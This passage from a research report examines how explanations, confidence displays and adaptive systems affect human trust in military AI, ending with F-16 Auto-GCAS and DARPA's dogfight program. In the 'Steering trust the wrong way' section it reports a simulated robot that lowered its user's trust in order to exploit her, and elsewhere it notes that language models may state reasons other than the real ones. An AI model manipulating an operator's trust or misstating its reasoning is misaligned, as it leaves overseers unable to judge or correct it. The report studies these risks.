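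DARPA pursued three technical strategies:

- Deep explanation modifies a neural network so that it learns features people can recognise, or adds a part that generates explanations. One team matched parts of a network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that the system could report that it had labelled an object a bicycle because it had both.
- Interpretable models use a more readable structure from the start, such as a list of rules or a diagram of causes and effects.
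- Model induction treats the original system as a black box. Researchers change its inputs, watch what happens to its outputs, and build a simpler model that behaves in roughly the same way.

Model induction works with any system, but its explanations describe a simpler model of that system. Where the model and the system differ, a user can understand the explanation perfectly and still be wrong about the system.

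Eleven teams developed explainable systems. Three worked on both data analysis and autonomous vehicles or agents, five on data analysis alone, and three on autonomy alone. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

The evaluation plan was good. People would do a task under four conditions: with a system that explained every output, with the same system giving partial explanations, with the same system giving none, and with a state-of-the-art system that could not produce explanations. Comparing the same system with and without explanations isolates their effect. Comparing the version without explanations to the state-of-the-art system shows what, if anything, the designers gave up to make their system explainable. Without this second comparison, a team could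 make its explanations look useful by adding them to a mediocre system.

The plan also called for separate measures of success. Evaluators would judge the quality of the explanation against set criteria, ask users how satisfied they were, test how well users understood the system, measure how well they did the task, and assess whether they knew when to trust the system and when not to. In the Florida team's account, a good explanation improves the user's mental model, her picture of how the system works. A better mental model improves her performance, and with experience she arrives at appropriate trust.

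Understanding a machine's judgement is useful, but people can understand it without knowing whether it is correct. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a presentation by Turek, Gunning's successor as programme manager, describes a study in which radiologists saw examples chosen to explain how an algorithm detected collapsed lungs. The radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition itself.

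DARPA had planned to test the teams' systems on common problems, but decided it would learn more from a wide range of tasks. The variety produced many ideas, but made it hard to tell which kind of explanation worked best, because the teams differed in their tasks and users as well as their explanations. The psychologists had also hoped to build a computational model of explanation, but ended up with descriptive ones.

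### What DARPA learned from 12,700 people

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, in person or by video call. The other 10,800, roughly 85 percent, worked unsupervised, many of them on online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small tasks. Nobody was watching whether they read the explanations. Most of them probably also had little to lose from a wrong answer, whereas trust, as Lee and See define it, involves some exposure to harm. The results may therefore be a better guide to how people use explanations when little is at stake than to how a drone operator would use them.

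Turek found that users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave only the decisions. He also reports that explanations improved performance only when the task was difficult enough for them to help. They helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases, but the mental effort of interpreting them could make performance worse.

These lessons conflict in practice. Explanations are most useful on hard tasks, when an operator has the least attention to spare. They are also most useful when the AI is wrong, but the operator doesn't know in advance when that will be. If an AI is right 95 percent of the time, she has to read about 20 explanations for each one that could reveal a mistake. Reading them all may take more effort than it saves, but if she starts skipping them, she may miss one that could have revealed a mistake.

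Turek also warns that measures can change over time, so a single session may not show how people will treat explanations once the novelty has worn off. He also reports that, in research on self-driving cars at the University of California, Berkeley, people trusted a system significantly more when they could give it advice than when it only explained itself. Correcting a system could improve calibration if the system then performs better and the user sees that it does, but a higher trust rating doesn't show that calibration improved.

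Some of the clearest gains went to people building and testing AI, rather than to those using it. DARPA had assumed that the most accurate methods were the hardest to explain. Gunning and Aha illustrate this trade-off with a chart that is a sketch, not a plot of measurements. A technique called guided zoom went against the assumption by using explanations to improve accuracy, without any user having to read them. It checks whether the parts of a picture that led to a classification match the evidence the system relied on in training, and uses the comparison to correct mistakes. Accuracy rose from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on pictures of birds, from 86.9 to 88.3 percent on dogs and from 87.5 to 88.9 percent on aircraft.

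Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used explanation tools to find poisoned classifiers, image-recognition systems that someone has tampered with so that a hidden trigger makes them give a wrong answer. Their tool helped a person estimate what the trigger might look like and then test it. As of September 2020, people using the tool did better than automated detection systems alone. A tester has time to examine a system closely and expects to find something wrong, so she reads explanations very differently from an operator in the middle of a mission.

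### After-Action Review for AI

A team at Oregon State University, one of the eleven in the programme, took this idea furthest. In *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe how the team moved from designing better explanations to designing a better way to use them.

In their first study, 124 participants watched an AI control a tank in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which of four areas the tank would attack, then saw what it did. One group also saw a map of what the AI had paid attention to, another saw bars showing the rewards it expected from each choice, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. At the end, everyone described in writing how the AI made its decisions. Only the group that saw both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group. Yet in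 all four groups, including that one, predictions varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group showed evidence of improving with practice.

The team then tried an AI that plans ahead, on the theory that an AI with a coherent picture of its world would be easier to explain. In a study of 22 people, the 11 who saw the planning AI's explanations made 48 comments that used an explanation to discuss the AI's reasoning, while the 11 who saw explanations without look-ahead made 20. But Dodge and colleagues noticed that participants were also spending effort on working out how to study the AI.

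They borrowed a solution from the Army, which devised the after-action review in the 1970s as a structured discussion of what happened in a training exercise and why. After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI) applies the same method to a machine's decisions. A facilitator leads one or more assessors through seven steps:

1. The facilitator explains the setting and its rules.
2. The facilitator explains what the AI is trying to achieve.
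3. For each decision under review, the facilitator goes over what was supposed to happen. In the team's studies, assessors also predicted the AI's next move.
4. An assessor identifies what did happen.
5. An assessor describes why it happened, using the AI's explanation.
6. An assessor writes down what the decision taught them, such as a change they would make to it.
7. After the last decision, an assessor draws lessons from all of them together.

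Assessors who first predict the AI's choice can compare it with their prediction. Otherwise, almost any move can seem reasonable once the AI has made it and given a reason.

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested the process on 65 people who had played strategy games but never taken a class in AI. Participants watched a recording of an AI losing a game based on *StarCraft 2*, in which two computer players buy troops and send them down two lanes to attack each other's bases. The recording stopped at two decisions, and participants looked for flaws in the AI's reasoning at each. Everyone saw the same explanation, a diagram showing moves the AI had considered, the replies it expected and its estimated chance of winning after each. A coin toss decided who would use the review process.

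The diagrams contained ten known flaws. In one, the AI predicted two new soldiers of a certain type in the next round, although only one building that could produce them was visible and each building makes one per round. In others, it predicted that a damaged base would regain health, which the game does not allow. A person who knew the rules could recognise the mistakes without knowing anything about neural networks.

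| Average per person | With AAR/AI (33 people) | Without AAR/AI (32 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Score for finding the ten flaws | 23% | 8% |
| Score for accuracy of reports | 18% | 12% |

The group that used the process found nearly three times as many flaws as the other group and did better on each of the ten. Khanna and colleagues also write that its members were almost six times as likely to find any particular flaw. That figure is an odds ratio (one group's odds of finding a flaw divided by the other's), so reading it as a ratio of probabilities exaggerates the difference.

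The process also had drawbacks. People who used it spent significantly more time on both decisions, although they did not report a significantly higher workload. They also raised more false alarms. They filed about 13 reports on average and earned credit for a little over two of the ten flaws, so around 11 reports either repeated a flaw or pointed to something else, compared with between five and six without the process. A developer would have to sort through those reports, which is worthwhile for a weapon or an aircraft but perhaps not for a game.

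The experiment made flaws easier to find than they would be elsewhere. The researchers told participants that the AI would lose, showed them only a part of the diagram known to contain mistakes, and exaggerated some flaws that earlier volunteers had rarely noticed. Even so, both groups missed more than three quarters of the flaws. The two-hour sessions probably contributed. These conditions don't undermine the comparison between the groups, because they applied to both.

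It is less clear which part of the process produced the benefit. The review group had to answer more questions, finish each row of the diagram before moving on, and could label each problem, while the other group could look around freely. Making people examine every row might have produced much of the benefit. This hardly matters to a military tester, since the whole process is inexpensive, but a researcher who wants to know why explanations so often go unused would want to investigate it next.

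Knowing where an AI fails should help people decide when to rely on it, which was the team's original purpose. But the experiment ended once participants had listed the AI's flaws. They did not then choose which decisions to leave to the AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether finding the flaws improved their calibration. The process also requires people to stop and think, so it suits testing and training better than a live mission.

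### Reasons compared with plain advice

Most research on explainable AI has tested explanations shown while a person is making a decision. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. It reports differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual scores vary.

People who had an AI's advice with an explanation scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people who had no help, so a randomly chosen person from the first group would outscore one from the second about 64 percent of the time. But this difference combines the benefit of the explanation with the benefit of the advice. People who got both scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher than people who got the advice alone (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). A randomly chosen person with an explanation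 would outscore one without it about 52 or 53 percent of the time, only slightly more than the 50 percent expected by chance.

Even that may overstate the advantage of explanations. Haag rated how likely each study's design and reporting were to bias its results. The advantage was 0.28 standard deviations in the studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns, and a statistically insignificant 0.05 in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall advantage was 0.07, and the confidence interval included zero.

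The results varied moderately, but five unusual estimates accounted for most of the variation. When Haag removed them, the average was 0.10 and the remaining results were fairly consistent, which suggests that the average doesn't hide many cases where explanations help a great deal. Haag also found no significant difference between explanations that highlight the most important inputs, those that show similar examples, and those that describe what would have changed the answer. The analysis therefore gives little reason to expect a large gain from switching between these formats.

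It doesn't rule out the Oregon team's approach, because Haag excluded studies in which people saw explanations only after finishing the task. Haag also excluded experiments in which the same person worked under several conditions, as in Mercado and colleagues' study. Classifying an image or a text is simpler than directing a group of vehicles, and an operator who can see an agent's plan may have more to check than someone looking at a highlighted photograph.

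### How explanations can increase overreliance

Haag measured accuracy, which can stay the same while calibration gets worse. In a task with only two possible answers, a person who rejects a wrong answer automatically chooses the right one. In the previous section's terms (p for the share of answers that are right, H and F for the rates at which people accept right and wrong ones):

Accuracy = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F)

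An AI might be right in 80 of 100 cases and give explanations that make all its answers sound more convincing, including the 20 wrong ones.

| | Advice alone | Advice with a persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 68 of 80 (H = 0.85) | 72 of 80 (H = 0.90) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 of 20 (F = 0.50) | 14 of 20 (F = 0.70) |
| Correct decisions | 78 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
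| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.04 | 0.76 |

The explanation left accuracy unchanged, but it made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they accepted four more of the AI's mistakes. Recording only accuracy would not have shown this. If the AI labels vehicles as hostile or friendly, accepting its mistakes could be the most harmful kind of error.

The problem gets harder to see as AI improves. With a very accurate AI, an explanation that merely persuades people to agree will look like a success in any test that measures only accuracy. Such an explanation raises accuracy whenever the increase in H, the share of the AI's right answers that people accept, is more than (1 − p)/p times the increase in F, the share of its wrong answers that they accept. That ratio is one quarter for an AI that is right 80 percent of the time and one nineteenth for an AI that is right 95 percent of the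 time. In the second case, accepting one percentage point more of the right answers would offset accepting 19 percentage points more of the wrong ones.

The RoboLeader experiment supports this concern, since additional information made people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. Haag also cites a 2023 study by Bauer and colleagues in which explanations changed how people weighed the rest of the information they had, biased their decisions and lowered their performance. Other researchers expect explanations to help by prompting people to give up a mistaken first guess and consider alternatives. Which effect is stronger may depend on what the person already believes and how easily she can check the explanation.

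Whether people could check the explanations may also be why DARPA found them most helpful when the AI was wrong, while other studies found that they could mislead. Mercado's participants faced errors that came from information outside the agent's plan, and Khanna's knew the rules that the AI's predictions broke. In both cases, people could compare something in the explanation with what they knew. They couldn't do this with RoboLeader's ambiguous information. If this account is right, designers should show operators information they can use to catch mistakes. An explanation that operators can't check gives them more reason to agree with the machine without helping them recognize when it is wrong.

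Language models make this question more pressing because they can produce a written reason for almost any answer. Haag's three kinds of explanation do not include these, so the small average benefit may not apply to them. A written argument is easier to read than a map of which inputs a neural network weighted most heavily, and it may contain facts that the reader can verify. But a model can write just as fluently in support of a wrong answer, and its stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer. A fair test would show people the same right and wrong answers with and without the written reasons, and measure how often they accepted right answers and wrong answers separately.

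## Can a machine report its own limits or correct its operator's trust?

A machine can usefully report its own limits if it estimates them accurately, which is hardest in unfamiliar conditions. In several experiments, people made better decisions when a system reported how confident it was in each case. Researchers have also built systems that estimate an operator's trust and try to correct it, but there is less evidence for these, and it comes mostly from simple tasks.

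A confidence report requires less judgment from an operator than an explanation does. She only has to decide whether, for example, a 60 percent chance that the machine is right is good enough for her decision, without evaluating the machine's reasons.

### Confidence displays

Ice can make an aircraft stall, and the right response depends on whether the ice is on the wings or the tail. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a neural-network aid that helped pilots detect and respond to icing. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

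Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. These results are good evidence of better calibration because they cover the pilots' actions as well as their estimates. Unlike an overall reliability figure, a changing confidence level supports resolution.

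### DARPA's competency programme

DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme (CAML), now complete, aimed to build learning systems that could report their own limits. Its launch announcement, *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), gives the example of a rider choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car can tell a person from an object with 90 percent accuracy and has done the task more than 1,000 times. The other is 99 percent accurate but has done it fewer than 100 times.

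On these numbers alone, the second car is the better choice. It was right in 98 of 99 cases, so its true accuracy is probably at least 94 percent. The first car was right in 900 of 1,000, which puts its accuracy between about 88 and 92 percent. The bigger problem with the second car's short record is that 99 cases may not include a flooded road or a child in a dark coat. A useful report therefore has to describe the conditions in which the accuracy was measured. DARPA's *CAML* page lists this among the programme's aims, along with reporting how a system does its task and where that approach applies.

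Keller's *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence* names the contractors as SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne and BAE Systems. BAE worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under a three-year, $5 million contract, according to ExecutiveBiz, and delivered its first software, MindfuL, in 2020.

Planer and Sierchio (2022), in *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, describe how BAE's system worked with a neural network that judged the distance to obstacles for a simulated self-driving car. The team generated 80,000 images in rain, snow, dusk and other conditions, and trained the network on half of them. The software learned which conditions affected the network's performance and predicted how well it would do. DARPA had asked for four measures of such predictions:

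- Coverage is the share of the conditions affecting performance that the software identifies. BAE reported more than 95 percent.
- Correctness is how often the software predicts the network's "strategy", meaning a group of similar internal activity patterns. BAE reported 90 percent when the software had to name a single strategy.
- Fidelity is how well predicted performance matches actual performance. BAE reported 80 percent for a high-level summary of a few combinations of conditions, and 99 percent when the software used all the detail it had learned.
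- Reliability is how often the system meets an operator's requirements, such as detecting 99 percent of obstacles in time when it is sunny. BAE gave no figure.

The summary was the less accurate version, which matters because an operator in a hurry may have time to read only that. The images also came from a single simulator and showed conditions the team had chosen, so the results provide little evidence about conditions nobody had thought of.

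### Robots that forecast their own success

A robot that plans its actions can estimate its chances of success by simulating the task before it starts. In the framework from *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), the robot simulates many attempts, compares the results with the user's standard, and reports its confidence in words. A separate report compares the robot's planning method with a more trusted one. In a study of 255 people who approved or cancelled a robot's deliveries, those who saw both reports did significantly better than the other groups, and trusted the robot only slightly more.

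In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) also tested what happens when the reports are wrong. In an online study, 155 people guided a simulated robot past craters and could switch between driving it themselves and letting it drive. Without knowing which kind they were getting, some saw reports from 100 simulated attempts at each task, while others saw reports the software had picked at random.

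Teams whose robot accurately reported its confidence failed less often than teams whose robot gave no report. Conlon and colleagues call the effect moderate, but their test statistic implies a small one (a Cramér's V of about 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1). People did more of the driving themselves when the robot reported low confidence, and they tended to do so whether or not the report was accurate, so an inaccurate report can do more harm than no report.

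Even an accurate forecast goes out of date when conditions change. In the DARPA-funded study *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) gave a simulated robot a way to detect this. As it moves, the robot compares what it sees with what its model predicted and calculates a surprise index, the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one it observed. Suppose the model gives a 60 percent chance of seeing no craters nearby, 30 percent for one, 8 percent for two and 2 percent for three. If the robot sees two craters, the only less likely outcome was seeing three, so the index is 0.02. That is below the threshold of 0.05, so the robot reruns its simulations from its current position.

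The researchers ran 100 delivery trials with each method. When obstacles moved partway through, the robot that updated its forecast completed significantly more deliveries than the one that kept its original forecast. When the obstacles stayed still, the two did equally well.

### When the machine's confidence is wrong

That simulated robot had an exactly correct model of how it moved, which no real robot has. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that a robot's forecast comes largely from its own model of the task, so a robot with a bad model can be confident and wrong. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who are bad at something overestimate how good they are.

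Their first reply is that the framework contains checks. Low confidence in the model casts doubt on a high forecast of success, and the robot can't lower the user's standard to make itself look better. But they concede that this gives only limited protection, and recommend comparing forecasts with results. One way is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability f and the outcome o, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

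Brier score = average of (f − o)²

A robot that always forecasts a 90 percent chance of success but succeeds only 60 percent of the time scores 0.33, where lower is better. If it always forecast 60 percent, it would score 0.24.

Other designers use a second program to estimate confidence. In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich trained a model to check a robot's initial self-assessment. On a simulated navigation task and a task with a real robot arm, the model distinguished success from failure well even when the self-assessment distinguished them poorly. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes a display that showed fighter pilots the chance of winning a dogfight within 30 seconds. A separate program estimated this chance from past performance in similar situations. The estimate was hard to compute, and Taylor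 concluded that it should probably combine self-assessment with an outside assessment.

None of these replies fully solves the problem of unfamiliar conditions, because each depends on past cases or on a model that may no longer apply. The most honest report may then be a warning that the conditions are unfamiliar, without a percentage. Aviation Today (2020) reported that MindfuL had a basic ability to detect environments that a system had not been trained for.

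### Systems that respond to the operator's trust

A confidence display leaves the operator to adjust her own trust. In the alternative design, the system also estimates how much she trusts it, from her behaviour or bodily signals, and intervenes when her trust doesn't match its competence.

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested a simple version on 116 people who used a simulated drone to look for potholes. The drone's automatic inspection was right 90 percent of the time in good weather and 50 percent in bad weather. The researchers expected people who inspected the images themselves to be right more than 75 percent of the time. The program warned people who chose automatic inspection when manual inspection was more reliable, if they had done the same at at least one of the previous two checkpoints.

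People who got no warnings kept relying on the drone in bad weather, even though the screen always showed the drone's reliability. Warnings significantly changed people's choices, and one of the warned groups had significantly higher sensitivity (d′) than the unwarned group. Warnings may reach people who have stopped looking at a display.

However, the program can misclassify low self-confidence as overtrust. An operator who correctly judges that the drone is right half the time, but thinks she would do even worse herself, will get a warning about the drone when she needs encouragement instead.

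Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, built a fuller version for sorting photographs into ten categories. In its second form, it works as follows:

1. An image classifier picks a label, and a second neural network, trained on the classifier's right and wrong answers, estimates how likely the label is to be right.
2. Another network predicts the person's trust on a scale from 0 to 100. It uses the classifier's record, its confidence, and whether the person has helped when asked and held back when not.
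3. A third network uses the predicted trust and the classifier's confidence to predict whether the person would help, and the system decides whether to ask.
4. The person has five seconds to decide whether to supply a label. She then sees the classifier's label and confidence, and rates her trust.

The researchers compared this with a system that used the classifier's own probability for its label as the confidence estimate, which is often high even when the label is wrong. Both classifiers were right 80 percent of the time, but people trusted the one with the trained confidence estimate about 40 percent more, and team performance was about 5 percent better. As in Mercado's study, the gain in performance is better evidence of calibration than the gain in trust. But only eight people took part in each of the two rounds, and the trust predictor needed data on whether earlier labels were right,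 which may not be available in time in a military system.

*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) describes a method that uses a contextual bandit and no estimate of trust. A contextual bandit is a program that learns from rewards which choice works best in which circumstances. This one takes the facts of a case and the opinions of the person and the AI, estimates the best answer, and marks each opinion as one to trust or not.

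They report rewards 10 to 38 percent higher on records from earlier experiments. With data from 21 endoscopists diagnosing bowel lesions, the best version earned about 7,858 of a possible 8,619 points, compared with 5,979 for the doctors using AI advice. But nobody saw the program's recommendations, so it isn't clear that people would have followed them.

The result for another dataset, on whether released defendants would break the terms of their release, is less impressive than it looks. The best version's totals were exact multiples of 100 and stayed the same across 100 reshufflings of the data. A program that gave every defendant the same extreme risk rating would produce that pattern, but it would not help anyone learn when to trust the AI.

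### Steering trust the wrong way

A system that adapts to its operator can adapt in the wrong direction. In the first round of Warmsley's experiment, the classifier asked for help whenever its confidence fell below 50 percent. Each time a person refused a request, the threshold dropped by five percentage points. An operator who trusts the machine too much is likely to refuse, so she would get fewer requests when she needed more. After ten refusals in a row, the threshold would reach zero and the requests would stop.

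A system that plans ahead can also manipulate trust without anyone intending it. In the simulations in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), a robot chose its actions using a model of how its user's trust would affect her behaviour. When the model assumed that a distrustful user would do the opposite of what the robot recommended, the robot lowered her trust to exploit that response. Rewarding the robot for gaining trust corrected the behaviour without much loss of performance, but such a reward also favours gaining trust even when the robot is unreliable.

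A strategy for building trust can mislead the operator even when it is well meant. Warmsley and colleagues describe an earlier table-clearing robot that learned to build trust by moving low-risk objects first, but success with plastic bottles is weak evidence that a robot can handle wine glasses.

To counter this kind of bias, Taylor argues that a calibrating system must sometimes tell its user to trust it less. Limiting the system to giving accurate information about its performance would also help. The Air Force has funded a more ambitious approach. Aptima's *Improving Trust Between Humans and AI Teammates in Mission-Critical Environments* describes TRUST'M, a $1 million project for intelligence analysts. The finished system is meant to change an AI assistant's behaviour to keep the analyst's trust in the right range, but this may make it harder for the analyst to judge how good the assistant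 is.

### Repairing trust after an error

People often trust a machine less after it makes a mistake, and researchers have tried several ways to win that trust back. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, summarise the results, drawing partly on a 2022 review by Esterwood and Robert:

- Apologies tend to work better soon after the error, and become less effective with time.
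- Explanations have mixed results, and work less well after a severe error.
- Promises have inconsistent effects, and researchers have often tested them only in combination with apologies or explanations.
- Demonstrated performance helps, since people's trust rises as they watch a robot complete tasks successfully.

No method of repairing trust has proved best. Webb and Hunt give no effect sizes and say little about how long any benefit lasts, so a designer can't tell how many successful tasks would restore as much trust as an apology.

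Repairing trust after a mistake improves calibration only if trust fell further than the mistake justified. Someone who already expects a machine to be wrong one time in ten should hardly change her mind after one mistake, so if her trust collapses, it should be restored. But if the mistake reveals that the machine can't work reliably in fog, her trust in it in foggy conditions should fall and stay low. She could learn about this limit from an accurate explanation, but not from an apology.

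Webb and Hunt instead propose "trust satisficing", which means aiming for enough trust for the task. A slow rover mapping an empty building needs less trust than a drone flying near civilians. When trust falls short, the team can try to raise it, or can give a person more control so that less trust is needed. When trust is too high, the robot can warn about its limitations. The team would agree before the mission on when to transfer control, and each robot would keep estimating how much its teammates trusted it.

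This has the advantage of making trust a means to completing the task safely. The proposal is still an outline, and Webb and Hunt have tested only parts of it. In one experiment, 22 people each worked with two robots, and changes in their trust correlated with how closely their movements matched those of the robot they used most. The researchers had deliberately interrupted communications, and one participant said afterwards that no trust remains once it has been broken.

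The trust a task requires can also be more than a machine's reliability justifies. If a crew doesn't trust an unreliable drone enough to fly it near civilians, raising their trust would meet the requirement but make the flight more dangerous. Webb and Hunt would have a person take control in that case. To hand over control by itself, the drone would need an accurate estimate of its own reliability.

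## How does pilots' trust change as they fly with automation?

Pilots' trust in automation can grow a lot as they fly with it, provided it works well and seldom gets in their way. Over three years, F-16 pilots went from moderate to very high trust in a system that can take control of the aircraft from them. It is harder to tell whether their trust also became better calibrated. High trust is appropriate only if pilots know when the system might fail and don't take greater risks because the system is there. Newer experiments, in which software flies a dogfight while the pilot does another task, could test calibration more directly, but officials have withheld some of the results.

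### How the F-16 avoids the ground

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground after losing their sense of which way is up or passing out in a hard turn. The Air Force and its partners spent three decades developing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) to prevent these crashes, and F-16 squadrons began flying with it in 2014. When the system predicts an imminent collision, it takes control, levels the wings, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then gives control back. Pilots can switch it off.

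Earlier systems only warned the pilot, which does not help an unconscious pilot, and they were prone to false alarms. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, describe the three rules that guided Auto-GCAS, in order of importance: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the collision. Avoiding the collision comes last because a pilot who finds the system annoying can turn it off, and it then cannot prevent any collisions.

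To find out how long the system could wait before acting, the developers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which helped to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. If a pilot pulls up two seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could still clear the ground, the system has those two seconds to act without annoying her. The developers call this interval the nuisance budget. Previous efforts had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, but the same height leaves a diving aircraft much less time than a level one.

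The system also shows pilots when it is about to act. Two chevrons on the head-up display move towards each other as the danger grows and meet when a collision is close.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who cared most about the lack of false alarms. They also liked the chevrons and the pull-up itself, which matched the one they had been trained to fly. These pilots had watched the system work many times, whereas most pilots in ordinary squadrons had to decide whether to trust it without ever having seen it take over.

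### Three years with F-16 squadrons

The Air Force Research Laboratory followed those pilots from 2015 to 2018 through yearly surveys and interviews. Lyons summarised the results in his 2021 briefing:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust in Auto-GCAS | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
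| Had experienced an activation | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, and early errors had made them uncertain about it. Some units flew with it off, and some pilots switched it off for formation flights. But pilots respected the test community that had approved it and could see why the Air Force wanted it. It had already saved someone, and technical explanations of the early errors also worked in its favour.

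Lyons says the "tipping point" came in the second year, with a video of the system saving a student pilot. By the third year, that video had become "kind of legendary", and pilots also knew about a save involving a student and an instructor.

From the second year, pilots had instructions to practise with the Pilot Activated Recovery System (PARS), which performs a recovery when the pilot asks for one. This let them learn how an automatic recovery feels without nearly hitting the ground first. By the third year some were also using PARS on operations, and Lyons reports that this increased their trust in Auto-GCAS.

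Trust rose even though pilots became increasingly worried in the second year about a new kind of nuisance activation. By the third year they were still waiting for a fix, but they understood the problem, could predict when it would occur and had some control over what happened. A predictable fault may damage trust less than a rarer one that seems unpredictable.

### Better calibrated or only more trusting?

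Some of this evidence does point to calibration. The researchers passed their findings to engineers, who used them to improve the system, so pilots had good reason to trust it more in the third year than in the first. Pilots who could predict the nuisance activations also had some resolution in their trust, since they knew which situations were likely to cause them. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) concluded after the first year's interviews that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately and kept a healthy scepticism about it.

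That conclusion came before most of the rise in trust. The later results are harder to interpret because the number of pilots surveyed fell by 46 percent over the three years, and the number interviewed fell by 39 percent. If pilots who disliked the system were more likely to drop out, average trust would have risen even if nobody had changed their mind. Dropouts alone probably can't explain such a large change, but they could have exaggerated it.

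By the third year, about two thirds of pilots had never experienced an activation, yet trust was "universal". Most pilots must therefore have based their trust on training, practice with PARS and what they heard from others. Stories are a poor guide to reliability, because the student's video would look the same whether Auto-GCAS saves nine out of ten pilots in danger or five. To tell the difference, a pilot would need to know how many pilots had been in danger and how many of them the system had failed to save. According to its developers, the system should prevent up to 98 percent of the kinds of crash that had happened in the past.

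Ho and colleagues also found that pilots tended to blame faults on hardware, which helped preserve the system's reputation. The pilots may well have been right, but good software doesn't make a pilot safer when her sensor has failed, so her trust in that aircraft's system should still fall.

How pilots fly matters most. They should leave Auto-GCAS on and otherwise fly as if they didn't have it. A pilot who does both can trust the system completely without harm. Lyons and colleagues warned in 2015 that pilots who expect the system to save them might fly more aggressively. They were also concerned that the chevrons, which show pilots how close they are to the ground, could encourage them to take greater risks.

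Ho and colleagues' interviews suggested that the chevrons might change how pilots flew. By the third year, chevrons were part of training and operations for strafing, in which a pilot dives at a target on the ground and fires the aircraft's gun. The chevrons may have made strafing safer by giving pilots a better sense of when to pull up, but they may also have encouraged pilots to continue their attacks to a lower height. Unlike a trust survey, flight recordings from before and after the system's introduction could settle the question, because they would show how close to the ground pilots were when they pulled up.

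The success of Auto-GCAS may not extend to every system that takes control. Future cockpits may monitor the pilot's body and take over some of the flying when she seems overloaded. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* warns that an abrupt takeover could surprise pilots, threaten their professional identity and make them less willing to rely on the system later. The system can't always wait for the pilot's permission, since she may be passing out. With Auto-GCAS, pilots can see the chevrons and often the ground, so they can usually tell why the system acted. They would find it much harder to check a computer's assessment that they were overloaded.

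### Software that flies the dogfight

Auto-GCAS flies the aircraft for a few seconds in an emergency, but in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, software flies throughout a dogfight. The pilot has to decide from moment to moment whether to watch it. Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* (2019) describes the reasoning behind the programme. The military expected fighter pilots to fly alongside increasingly capable drones and lead them, and a pilot who has to watch every turn her own aircraft makes has little attention left for leading.

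DARPA first tested whether software could dogfight. Eight companies entered agents in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a series of simulated tournaments described in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024). In 2020 the winning agent beat an experienced fighter pilot 5–0. *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022), a briefing by an Air Force colonel who directed operational testing of the F-35, attributes the win to the agent's superior aiming and decisions. The result shows how well the software fought in a simulator, but not how far a pilot would trust it with her life.

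Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat* describes how University of Iowa researchers studied trust by dividing the pilot's attention. While software flew the dogfight, the pilot worked as a mission commander on other tasks, and sensors in the helmet tracked where she looked. The researchers studied whether she spent more time on those tasks, which would suggest she trusted the software, or kept looking up to check on the fight or took back the controls, which would suggest she didn't.

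But total looking time can't show whether a pilot's trust is calibrated, for the same reason that the share of labels an operator accepts can't. Suppose two pilots each watch the dogfight for 30 seconds out of 100, and the software flies dangerously for 20 of those 100 seconds:

| | Pilot A | Pilot B |
|---|---|---|
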